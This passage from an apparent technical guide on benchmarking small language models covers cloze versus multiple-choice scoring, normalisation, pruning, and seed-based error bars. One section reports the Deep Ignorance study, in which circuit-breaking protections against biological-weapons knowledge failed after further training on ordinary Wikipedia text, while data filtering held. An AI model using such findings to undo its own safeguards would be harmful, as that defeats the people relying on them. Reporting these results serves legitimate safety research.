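| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 25.3 | 80.6 | 27.7 | 79.0 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 50.0 | 80.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

Falcon-7B answers four in five ARC-Easy questions correctly in the cloze form and one in four in the multiple-choice form. Biderman and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-NeoX-20B.

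On ARC-Challenge, Gu and colleagues describe the weakest eight of the 15 models as near chance in the multiple-choice form and above chance in the cloze form. These models score 24.1% to 28.1% in the multiple-choice form and 31.4% to 49.7% in the cloze form. The description omits StableLM2-1.6B, which ranks sixth from the bottom overall but scores 50.6% in the multiple-choice form. It handles the answer letters much better than several models with four times as many parameters, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can use this form.

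### When models learn to use the letters

OLMo-7B-0424 is a later version of OLMo-7B with the same number of parameters. Its ARC-Challenge score is about 5 points higher in the cloze form and 40 points higher in the multiple-choice form. Most of the 40-point gain must come from learning to use the answer letters, since a comparable gain in scientific knowledge should have raised the cloze score more.

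Gu and colleagues also tracked OLMo-7B-0424's MMLU scores during training. At first its cloze score rose while its multiple-choice score stayed at chance. After about 400 billion tokens, the model began to learn the multiple-choice form, and its score in that form overtook the cloze score, which was levelling off. The finished model scores 54.4% in the multiple-choice form and 42.4% in the cloze form.

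Hugging Face's standard trial uses 45 billion tokens, about a ninth of that. A developer who compared two training datasets at that point with multiple-choice MMLU would probably see two scores near 25% and learn nothing about which dataset was better. The 400 billion figure comes from one model on one benchmark, so it isn't a general threshold. A model trained on many exam questions could learn the format sooner.

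For strong models, the cloze form is the misleading one. Llama3-70B scores 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when the prompt includes the options and 69.0% when it doesn't, which is five times as many errors. Part of the reason is that some questions make no sense without the options. No model can sensibly judge "none of the above" without the other answers, and the right answer to a question such as "Which of these is the best conductor?" may only be the best of the four listed. Cloze scores therefore have a ceiling well below 100%, and strong models' scores cluster beneath it.

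### Does the cloze form reward fluent wording?

A sceptic could say that the cloze form is an unnatural test and that small models beat chance on it only because right answers read more like ordinary text. On this view, the multiple-choice score near 25% is the accurate measure of their ability.

Whether the form is unnatural depends on the question. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared both forms on 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, without demonstrations. On average, the multiple-choice form scored 24 to 36 points higher on ARC, MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. The cloze form scored higher by 36 points on HellaSwag, 18 on PIQA and 8 on WinoGrande. These three benchmarks mostly involve continuing a text, which is what a base model learns to do, so listing the options is less natural there. With up to ten demonstrations, the gaps narrowed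 but often didn't close.

Lee and colleagues worked with models that can mostly use the answer letters, so their results don't contradict the finding that weaker models do better on ARC in the cloze form. A benchmark can suit the multiple-choice form and still be useless in that form for a model that hasn't learned to answer by letter.

They also choose a form for each question separately. Hand-written rules based on question type didn't reliably raise scores, but a small classifier trained on the models' own results did. However, the classifier also receives the position of the right answer as an input, so it could favour whichever form happens to get that question right. This makes the gains hard to interpret as evidence of hidden knowledge.

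The charge about fluent wording is easier to test, because PMI corrects for how likely each answer is without the question. If Pythia-1B beat chance only because the right answers sounded better, PMI should bring its scores down to chance level. Gu and colleagues' results for Pythia-1B show what happens instead:

| Benchmark | Chance level | No normalisation | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
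| OpenBookQA | 25% | 20.2% | 28.6% | 40.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 26.1% | 28.4% | 31.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 56.5% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 39.2% | 48.0% | 41.0% |
| PIQA | 50% | 70.3% | 68.9% | 60.1% |

On OpenBookQA, common wording pulls the model towards wrong answers. Without normalisation, the model scores 2.5 standard deviations below chance, and PMI doubles the score. The ARC-Challenge result also no longer looks like guessing. A near-chance cloze score can therefore come from the choice of normalisation, just as a near-chance multiple-choice score can come from the answer letters.

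PIQA fits the sceptic's view better. PMI cuts Pythia-1B's chance-centred accuracy there by about half, which means much of its score depends on how likely each solution is by itself. That dependence may be legitimate. If a household object behaves impossibly in one solution, a model can assign that solution a low probability without using the goal, and this arguably reflects the everyday knowledge that PIQA is meant to test. Even with PMI, accuracy is 60.1%, more than 6 standard deviations above guessing.

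PMI doesn't remove every superficial cue. An answer that repeats a word from the question may score higher whether or not it is right. But the sceptic's argument can't explain most of the gap between the two forms, and for a small model the cloze score is usually more informative. If both scores are near chance, the probability of the correct answer may still show differences between models, because it can rise before accuracy does.

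### Models that pick the answer but can't produce it

A score well above chance has the opposite weakness, since a model may choose the right option without being able to write it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found this in pruned models, which have had some of their weights removed to save memory. Wen and colleagues used a pruning method called WANDA to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then tested it on questions in nine languages, with a passage to answer from in each prompt. The model wrote its answer freely in one test, and in the other they compared the log-probabilities of four possible answers.

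Of the questions that the original model got right in both the multiple-choice and written-answer tests, the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. A developer who checked only the multiple-choice score would have missed most of the damage.

In many of these cases, the right answer had dropped only a few places in the model's ranking. Its first token had a median rank of 3.5, and free generation in this test always takes the top-ranked token. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, pruning lowered the share of questions with at least one right answer only from 57.0% to 56.3%. A single demonstration also reduced the gap between the original and pruned models, from 12.5 points to 1.0 in Arabic and from 23.5 to 5.5 in Swahili.

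Some of the lost answers may not be errors. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer but includes 1427, and the automatic marking counted it as wrong.

The multiple-choice test may also have been too easy. The wrong options were right answers to other questions, so the model could often have found the right one by checking which option appeared in the passage. Wen and colleagues repeated the test with wrong options spelled more like the right answer, and got almost the same result. But these options also came from other questions, so the shortcut would still have worked.

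The effect was weaker in small models of the same family. When Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, pruning clearly hurt free generation more than multiple choice only in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. In the smaller ones, it hurt both about equally or hurt multiple choice more. But Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, also showed a large gap. A developer of small models can't assume that the two abilities change together, and has to test generation separately if the product needs it.

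### When chance level is the goal

Developers normally want scores far above chance, but in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted scores near chance on one subject, knowledge useful for biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that might teach this knowledge. Their stricter filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. If the filter worked, the models should do no better than guessing on that subject and, on everything else, as well as models trained on unfiltered data.

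The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option biology questions. Experts wrote these harmless questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the strictly filtered one 39.9%, so the filter appeared to have removed only about half of the advantage over guessing, which would score 25%.

But a program can beat 39.9% without any knowledge of biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three larger models the options without the questions, and these scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the right answer to 405 questions from the options alone. Removing these questions left 868 that should be more resistant to shortcuts.

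They also made a cloze version, which prevents the model from comparing the options. They left out 197 questions that don't work in this format, such as those with "Both A and C" among the answers.

| Question set | Questions | Unfiltered model | Strictly filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, multiple-choice form | 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| Shortcut questions only | 405 | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| Shortcut-resistant questions | 868 | 43.2%* | 34.7%* |
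| Cloze form | 1,076 | 36.3% | 24.4% |

*A separate set of results in the same paper gives 43.0% and 35.4%.

The filtered model scores at chance in the cloze form, but more than 6 standard deviations above chance on the shortcut-resistant questions. It may have learned some of the material anyway, but shortcuts could also explain this result, because the resistant set excludes only questions that all three larger models guessed correctly. Based on their overall scores, the best of those models would still get about 34% of the remaining questions right without seeing them, which is close to the filtered model's score.

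A near-chance score could also mean that the filtered model had trouble with the format, as Falcon-7B does with letters. O'Brien and colleagues considered this because the filter might have removed exam-style documents along with the biology. They trained an unfiltered model and a less strictly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Each gained about 2 points on the shortcut-resistant questions, so the gap of roughly 10 points between them barely changed. The strictly filtered model also kept nearly all of its score on MMLU (43.2%, compared with 44.9% without filtering) and did about as well on PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. The model could clearly take such tests, so missing knowledge is the better explanation.

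Low scores can also come from knowledge that is still in the model but suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, which is training that disrupts the processing of hazardous text. This lowered the multiple-choice scores even more than filtering did. But when they trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-breaking protection quickly failed, while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject didn't change. Harmless text can't have taught the circuit-broken models the hazardous biology, so they must have had that knowledge all along. The scores before the Wikipedia training didn't show which models still had it.

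Even the cloze result doesn't show that the filtered model knows nothing about the subject. With 1,076 questions, a score of 24.4% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the model's true accuracy could be as high as 27%. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, it could know the answers to almost 3% of the questions. The unfiltered model also scores only 11 points above chance on the cloze version, so a partial loss of knowledge would be hard to measure.

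The test also measures only what the model can recall without help. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had not learned the relevant facts in training, but they did well on a separate set of questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

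## What does the ± after a score cover?

The 2.6-point margin on the filtered model's cloze score covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. Retraining the same model from different random starting weights would also have changed its score, and the margin doesn't show by how much.

The figure the harness prints after the ±, called an item standard error, has the same limit. In papers, the ± can also refer to the spread between training runs, between draws of demonstrations, or between a model's checkpoints. For one group of 7B models on ARC-Challenge, two such figures are 0.8 and 2.7 points, so a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge a 2-point difference.

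### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The number after a ± can be a standard deviation, a standard error or the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. The standard deviation measures how far single values typically lie from their mean. The standard error measures how far the sample mean is likely to be from the true mean. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *w2d error bars* explain that a sample's mean is random because a second sample would have a different one. For n independent values, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. If researchers repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true mean.

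Suppose a model scores 34.1% on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge. Each question is scored 0 or 1, and these scores have a standard deviation of 47.4 points. Dividing the standard deviation by √1,172 gives a standard error of 1.4 points, so the 95% interval is 34.1 ± 2.7. For results like this, some papers print ±1.4 and others print ±2.7.

The same distinction applies to training runs. In another invented example, a team trains a model five times with different training seeds, the random numbers that fix the starting weights, the data order or both. The five models score 33.2%, 34.8%, 34.1%, 33.5% and 34.9%. The standard deviation is 0.8 points, which is roughly how far a sixth run would land from the average. The seed standard error is 0.8/√5, or 0.3 points, which is how precisely the five runs determine that average. More runs would reduce the standard error but not the standard deviation.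 (With so few runs, a 95% interval needs a larger multiplier than 1.96.)

### What can change between two scores

| What changes | What its spread shows | What it takes to measure |
|---|---|---|
| questions | how the same model would do on other questions of the same kind | a calculation on one run's question scores |
| demonstrations | how the same model would do with other solved examples in the prompt | more test runs |
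| starting weights | how a model trained the same way from other random weights would do | more training runs |
| data order | how a model trained on the same texts in another order would do | more training runs |
| checkpoint | how the model would have done if training had stopped slightly earlier | tests of saved copies |
| sampled answers | how the same model would do if it wrote its answers again | more test runs; no such variation in log-likelihood scoring |

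A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights that the developer saves during training.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides all these sources of noise into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from anything that can change the answer to a fixed question, including the prompt format and the training seed. Their variances add up to the total variance. Data noise never shows up when researchers rerun a test on the same questions, however many seeds they try.

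Wang illustrates this with two models that answer 100 true/false questions and get 50 and 52 right. If each model always answers a given question the same way, every rerun will show the same 2-point lead. But a model that can answer half of all such questions would typically score about 5 points above or below 50 on a different set of 100, so the lead is poor evidence that one model is better.

### The item standard error and its clustered form

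*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar questions. The item standard error then measures how far the score is likely to be from the model's average on that supply. For right-or-wrong questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is almost identical to the harness's formula. The supply is hypothetical, and benchmark creators usually select and filter their questions instead of drawing them at random, so the standard error doesn't account for how the score might change with a different style of question.

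The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Many reading tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, since a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller therefore recommends a clustered standard error, where a cluster is a group of related questions:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows, but if the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel and the standard error stays about the same.

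Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (arithmetic in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

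Clustering DROP's questions by passage triples the standard error. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP's 9,622 questions are only as informative as about 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H also has several questions per passage, but clustering barely changes its standard error, so the number of questions per passage isn't enough to predict the correction. The harness's standard formula treats all questions as independent, so a researcher using a reading test of this kind has to calculate the clustered standard error from the question logs.

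### Randomness that the item standard error already includes

Miller splits the score on a question into two parts, sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. The first part, xᵢ, is the model's average score on that question over many attempts, and εᵢ is the random deviation in a single attempt. If the deviations on different questions are independent, the squared standard error is

SE² = ( Var(x) + average variance of ε ) / n

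The ordinary item standard error includes any randomness that affects each question separately, such as randomly sampled answers or the harness's random demonstrations. It can't measure a shift that affects many questions together, such as one caused by the model's weights or by a fixed set of demonstrations.

For tests with written answers, researchers can reduce the random part by having the model answer each question several times. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question reduce the score's variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. Adding answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

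Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always writes its most likely answer, doesn't solve the problem. The model would then get each true/false question in this example either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions and leaves the total variance unchanged. Accuracy from log-likelihood scoring is also all-or-nothing on each question. Miller recommends instead scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the right answer, where the test allows it.

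Sampling noise can be large on short tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds for each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on two mathematics tests of 30 and 40 questions. Independent sampling on 30 questions can give a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure is hard to explain that way and may be the gap between the best and worst runs. In either case, one run of such a test is a poor basis for comparing models, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten.

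### Ten 7B models that differ only in their starting weights

Measuring the effect of retraining directly requires training the same model more than once. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with the Llama-2-7B architecture on 210 billion tokens each. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers saved 21 checkpoints from each run and tested all 210 checkpoints.

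For each benchmark, they calculated the standard deviation across the ten models at each checkpoint and averaged the 21 results. They compared this average with the average 95% interval for a single model, which reflects only the choice of questions. The interval column below gives the distance from the score to either end of the interval. Dividing that distance by 1.96 gives the item standard error, which is fairer to compare with a standard deviation.

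| Benchmark | Questions | Mean final score | Seed standard deviation | 95% interval (±) | Item standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 78.80 | 2.15 | 8.30 | 4.23 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.71 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 1.40 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.93 | 0.41 | 1.99 | 1.02 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.08 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| MMLU-Cloze | 14,042 | 37.47 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.86 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
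| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.69 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Big Bench (Hard) | 6,511 | 29.10 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.55 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that the seed standard deviation is generally well below the 95% interval. This is partly because the interval extends almost two standard errors on each side. The seed standard deviation is about half a standard error on the first five benchmarks in the table, slightly more than one on TriviaQA, and more than one and a half on MMLU and Big Bench (Hard).

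A seed standard deviation clearly above the item standard error means that a new seed raises or lowers the score on many questions together. If a new seed changed the answers to individual questions independently, the variance of the accuracy across seeds would be Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n², where n is the number of questions and pᵢ is the share of all possible seeds that get question i right. This variance can't exceed p(1 − p)/n, the square of the item standard error, where p is the average accuracy.

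On MMLU, scores probably vary between seeds because these models can't yet use the answer letters. Each model may pick a different letter most often, and if the right answers aren't spread evenly over A to D, which letter it picks affects its score on the whole test. The seed standard deviation is less than half as large on the cloze version, which scores the text of each answer instead of its letter.

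Madaan and colleagues also measured whether scores rise steadily during training. Their monotonicity measure is a rank correlation between a model's score and the amount of training. It is 1 if every checkpoint beats all earlier ones and about 0 if the order is random. It is 0.09 for MMLU and 0.95 for MMLU-Cloze. Ignoring ties, the later of two checkpoints therefore scores higher about 55% of the time on MMLU and 97% of the time on MMLU-Cloze.

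### Data order and neighbouring checkpoints

Madaan and colleagues kept the data order fixed, which might hide part of the variation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 300M-parameter models on the same 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the loss on held-out text was 0.0076 across five models with different starting weights, 0.0072 across five with different data orders, and 0.0082 across five that differed in both.

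If the two effects were independent and their variances added, the third figure should have been √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or 0.0105, rather than 0.0082. Kim and colleagues see their result as consistent with earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation. Once two runs have diverged for any reason, a second reason adds little variation. But five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, with a typical error of about a third, so the result doesn't rule out that the variances add. The experiment also measured loss, not benchmark accuracy.

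Heineman and colleagues compared the two effects on benchmarks by training twenty 1B models on about 100 billion tokens each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. This took 23,000 GPU-hours. Because few developers would use that much compute just to find the size of an error bar, the researchers looked for a substitute in the checkpoints near the end of a single run, which a developer usually saves anyway.

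Scores vary noticeably even between these checkpoints. ARC-Challenge accuracy varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of 1B training. For each benchmark, Heineman and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the late-checkpoint scores by their average. They did the same for the differences between runs, after averaging each run's last 20 checkpoints so that checkpoint noise wouldn't count twice. Across benchmarks, late-checkpoint noise correlated closely with both starting-weight noise (R² = 0.82) and data-order noise (R² = 0.86). R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains.

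A developer can therefore use late checkpoints to identify benchmarks that are likely to be unstable under retraining. BoolQ, for example, has little item noise but a lot of checkpoint noise, so the harness's standard error makes it look more dependable than it is. A high R² doesn't mean that checkpoint noise and seed noise are equally large, so checkpoint noise can't simply replace the seed standard deviation. Dividing both by the average score may also strengthen the correlation, because a benchmark with very low scores tends to have high relative noise on both measures. As Wang points out, checkpoint noise can shrink to zero if training converges, although a new run could still converge to a different result.

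### Seed effects in models with 14 million to 3 billion parameters

The largest public set of repeated runs covers much smaller models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs to the original for each of five Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, making ten runs per size. Each seed changes both the starting weights and how the training text is divided into batches, so the runs can't separate the two effects. The researchers tested the models with the lm-evaluation-harness.

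Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds at all five sizes. That consistency isn't informative on ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande and two other hard tests, because every model scored about the same as random guessing on them. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for unusual runs on four tasks where all sizes beat chance, and flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found only two, both with 410 million parameters. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

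Two bad runs in ten is a serious risk for a team that trains each model only once. A standard deviation describes this risk poorly because most runs are similar and a few fail, rather than all varying a little. The training loss can help identify a failed run. Statistics of the model's weights also showed the two bad runs diverging from the others long before their scores dropped, but predicting the final score reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much computing.

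Accuracy can be stable across seeds even when many individual answers differ. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers between seeds using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was only about 0.5 on ARC-Easy. If the models choose each of the four options about equally often, this means they give different answers to some 38% of the questions. These differences mostly cancel out in the accuracy. Even if every one were between a right and a wrong answer, and they were independent, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds would be only 0.9 points on ARC-Easy's 2,376 questions.

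More recent experiments cover the sizes that developers commonly use for trials:

- At 400 million parameters, *ReScraper* (2026) compares two methods of cleaning web text with five training runs each. On an overall benchmark score called Core, the standard deviations were 0.39 and 0.36 points. The averages were 15.4 and 14.2, and the worst run with the better method still beat the best run with the other. The paper's main results use one run of each, which puts the gap at 1.4 points instead of the 1.2 between the averages.
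- At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that random starting weights or data order can change accuracy by 2 to 4 points.
- At 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives average scores of 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% for three seeds, a standard deviation of 0.25 points. But scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, differed by 1.6 points among the same three models.

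Allen-Zhu's figure looks much larger than the others partly because it is a swing between runs, not a standard deviation. The best and worst of ten normally distributed results are about three standard deviations apart on average, so Madaan and colleagues' standard deviation of 0.80 on ARC-Challenge would correspond to a gap of about 2.5 points. The other two experiments also average over several benchmarks, which cancels much of the noise. Scores on individual benchmarks can be unstable even when their average is stable, as the BLiMP scores show.

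### When retraining matters more than the choice of questions

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report a much larger seed effect from fine-tuning existing models to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training recipes, they repeated one with only the random seed changed. The seed determined the starting values of the newly added weights and the order of the data. Three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. Every difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain was smaller than this range.

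The reported sampling error is ±3.4 points, and the reported training variation is roughly twice that. These two figures seem to be of different kinds. With 1,000 equally weighted questions, the standard error is at most 1.6 points, so ±3.4 is probably a 95% interval, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7. On that reading, the standard deviation across training seeds is about two and a half times the standard error from sampling questions. For the 7B models on ARC-Challenge, it is about half the standard error.

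The estimate is very uncertain because it depends mostly on one bad run. If scores were normally distributed, a standard deviation of 4.4 from three runs would be consistent with a true standard deviation of about 2 to 28 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the result looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. In the bad run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and the score on logic questions was about 20 points lower. Changing the seed also cut the share of true statements that one of their models labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. A change like this affects hundreds of questions at once, so the seed effect can be larger than the item standard error.

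Several differences between the experiments could explain why their ratios are so far apart:

- What the seed changes. Madaan and colleagues varied only the starting weights, while Kirouane and Petrocheilos also varied the data order. The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that this explains little of the gap.
- The size of the benchmark. The item standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows, but a shift that affects the whole test doesn't. If such a shift has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the model gets half the questions right, it is small beside the item standard error on 1,000 questions (1.6 points) but larger than the one on 14,000 (0.4 points).
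- The stage of training. In Madaan and colleagues' final checkpoints, the seed standard deviation on HellaSwag was 0.12 points, compared with an average of 0.21 over the whole of training. On HumanEval, a programming test, it was higher at the end (1.75 compared with 1.11). Fine-tuning can be especially unstable when there is little data. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes large differences between seeds for an earlier generation of models, particularly on small datasets.

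The type of task makes the last two explanations more convincing for the Greek experiment. Its models had to write out their reasoning and end with an answer in a fixed format, so a bad run could fail in more ways than it could under log-likelihood scoring. A developer of small base models shouldn't expect a 4-point seed standard deviation on HellaSwag, or assume that HellaSwag's 0.2 points applies to a fine-tuned model that writes its answers.

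### Choosing and reporting an error bar

Madaan and colleagues argue that the seed standard deviation is closer to what a developer needs for comparing two training datasets, because both models answer the same questions and a hard set lowers both scores. Wang objects that differences between seeds on a fixed test leave out the choice of questions. Which view is right depends on the claim. Seed variation is enough for the claim that one dataset produces higher scores on these 1,165 ARC-Challenge questions. But the questions are only a sample of school science, so a claim that one dataset teaches more of it needs an uncertainty that also includes the choice of questions.

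More training runs can't remove that second part. Suppose that, for the 7B models on ARC-Challenge, a new seed changes answers independently. Seeds then account for 0.80² of the squared item standard error (1.40²), and the questions account for the rest. Averaging five runs would reduce the total uncertainty only from 1.4 points to 1.2, and an unlimited number would still leave 1.1. Researchers who compare two models on the same questions can remove much of the remainder by analysing the differences question by question.

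A single training run gives no seed standard deviation, so the paper should state that there was only one run. With several runs, it should give the number of runs, their individual scores, the seed standard deviation and the item standard error. For the five invented runs at the start of this section, the entry could read "34.1%, mean of five training runs; seed standard deviation 0.8; item standard error of one run 1.4; 1,172 questions". The individual scores take up little space and show whether the spread comes from ordinary variation or from one failed run.

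## When is a difference between two small models real?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new learning-rate schedule (recipe B) produces better models than the old one (recipe A). The developer trains each recipe three times, using the same three training seeds for both, and tests all six models on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge. These scores are invented:

| Training seed | Recipe A | Recipe B | B minus A |
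|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 42.0 | 42.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 41.6 | 42.4 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Recipe B leads by 0.8 points on average. Whether this counts as a real difference depends on which error bar the developer uses:

| Method | What could change in a repeat | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ standard error | Value needed | 95% interval for the gap | Real? |
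|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item standard errors of single runs | the questions | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.96 | −3.2 to 4.8 | no |
| Unpaired seeds, 1.96 rule | the training runs | 0.34 | 2.34 | 1.96 | 0.1 to 1.5 | yes |
| Unpaired t-test on seeds | the training runs | 0.34 | 2.34 | 2.78 | −0.1 to 1.7 | no |
| Paired t-test on seeds | the training runs | 0.10 | 8.0 | 4.30 | 0.4 to 1.2 | yes |

### Unpaired and paired tests on seeds

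Each method divides the gap by its standard error and compares the result with a critical value. If the two recipes were equally good, the ratio should exceed that value in only 5% of experiments. The unpaired test treats the six runs as two separate groups, with variances of 0.16 and 0.19:

t = 0.8 / √( 0.16/3 + 0.19/3 ) = 2.34

The usual critical value of 1.96 assumes that the developer knows the true standard deviations, but three runs give only a rough estimate of them. Sometimes three scores are close together by luck, which makes the standard error too small and the ratio too large. Student's t-distribution allows for this by raising the critical value to 2.78 for two groups of three runs. With 1.96, the developer would wrongly find a difference between equally good recipes about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

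Welch's version of the test also allows for one recipe varying more than the other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) prefers it, citing work by Colas and colleagues on random seeds. Here, Welch's test raises the critical value only from 2.78 to 2.79.

The paired test uses only the three differences: 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Seed 2 gave both recipes their best score, and subtracting removes this shared effect. The standard error falls to 0.10, which outweighs the higher critical value of 4.30.

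Pairing runs by seed makes sense if the seed gives both recipes something in common, such as the same starting weights and data order. If the recipes use different architectures, "seed 2" is only a label. The paired test is still valid then, but it is usually less likely than the unpaired one to detect a real difference. Even shared starting weights and data order may not help much. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that a single small disturbance produces most of the variation between runs. Changing the recipe is also a disturbance, so it could remove most of what the paired runs had in common.

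The developer has to choose the pairs and the test before seeing the scores. If the same six scores were paired differently, giving differences of 1.7, 0.2 and 0.5, the paired ratio would be only 1.7. Running both tests and reporting the more favorable result raises the false-positive rate above 5%.

Both tests also assume that scores are roughly normally distributed, which three seeds can't confirm. This assumption matters because training sometimes fails outright, as it did in two of the ten 410M Pythia runs described earlier. A sign test avoids the assumption, but three differences would all have the same sign by chance 25% of the time, so no result from three pairs could pass at the 5% level. The minimum is six pairs, and all six differences would need to have the same sign.

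### A gain that stays the same while the baseline moves

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* has a real example of paired seeds. The method trains a model on artificial bracket sequences for 500 steps before ordinary training begins. Each model has a counterpart that skips this phase. The researchers repeated one comparison, at 3 billion parameters, with three seeds:

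| Seed | Ordinary training | Gain on the benchmark average | Gain on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 54.0 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 54.5 | +1.7 | +0.9 |

The baseline score varies by 0.5 points between seeds, while the gain varies by 0.2. From these rounded figures, the paired 95% interval for the gain is about 1.5 to 2.1 points. An unpaired test gives about 1.3 to 2.3, which is also above zero, so the result doesn't depend on pairing. On BLiMP, the grammar test, the interval is −1.3 to 1.8, so these six models aren't enough to tell whether the method helps or hurts.

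The researchers chose this comparison partly because it had the largest gain of their four data mixtures at that model size. A result chosen for being large tends to shrink when repeated. But the two added seeds, which played no part in the choice, gave gains of 1.9 and 1.7. This is good evidence for one model size and one data mixture. The other comparisons in the paper use single runs.

### Why three-seed error bars mislead

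Many papers plot the mean of three seeds with a bar of one standard error on each side. For three normally distributed scores, the probability that a bar of k standard errors covers the true mean is k/√(k² + 2). With k = 1 this is 1/√3, or 58%, compared with 68% when the standard deviation is known.

| Seeds | Coverage of ±1 standard error | Coverage of ±1.96 standard errors | Multiplier for 95% coverage |
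|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 12.71 |
| 3 | 58% | 81% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 63% | 88% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 66% | 92% | 2.26 |

Some recent pre-training papers do use the right multiplier. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, multiplies by 4.30 for its three seeds.

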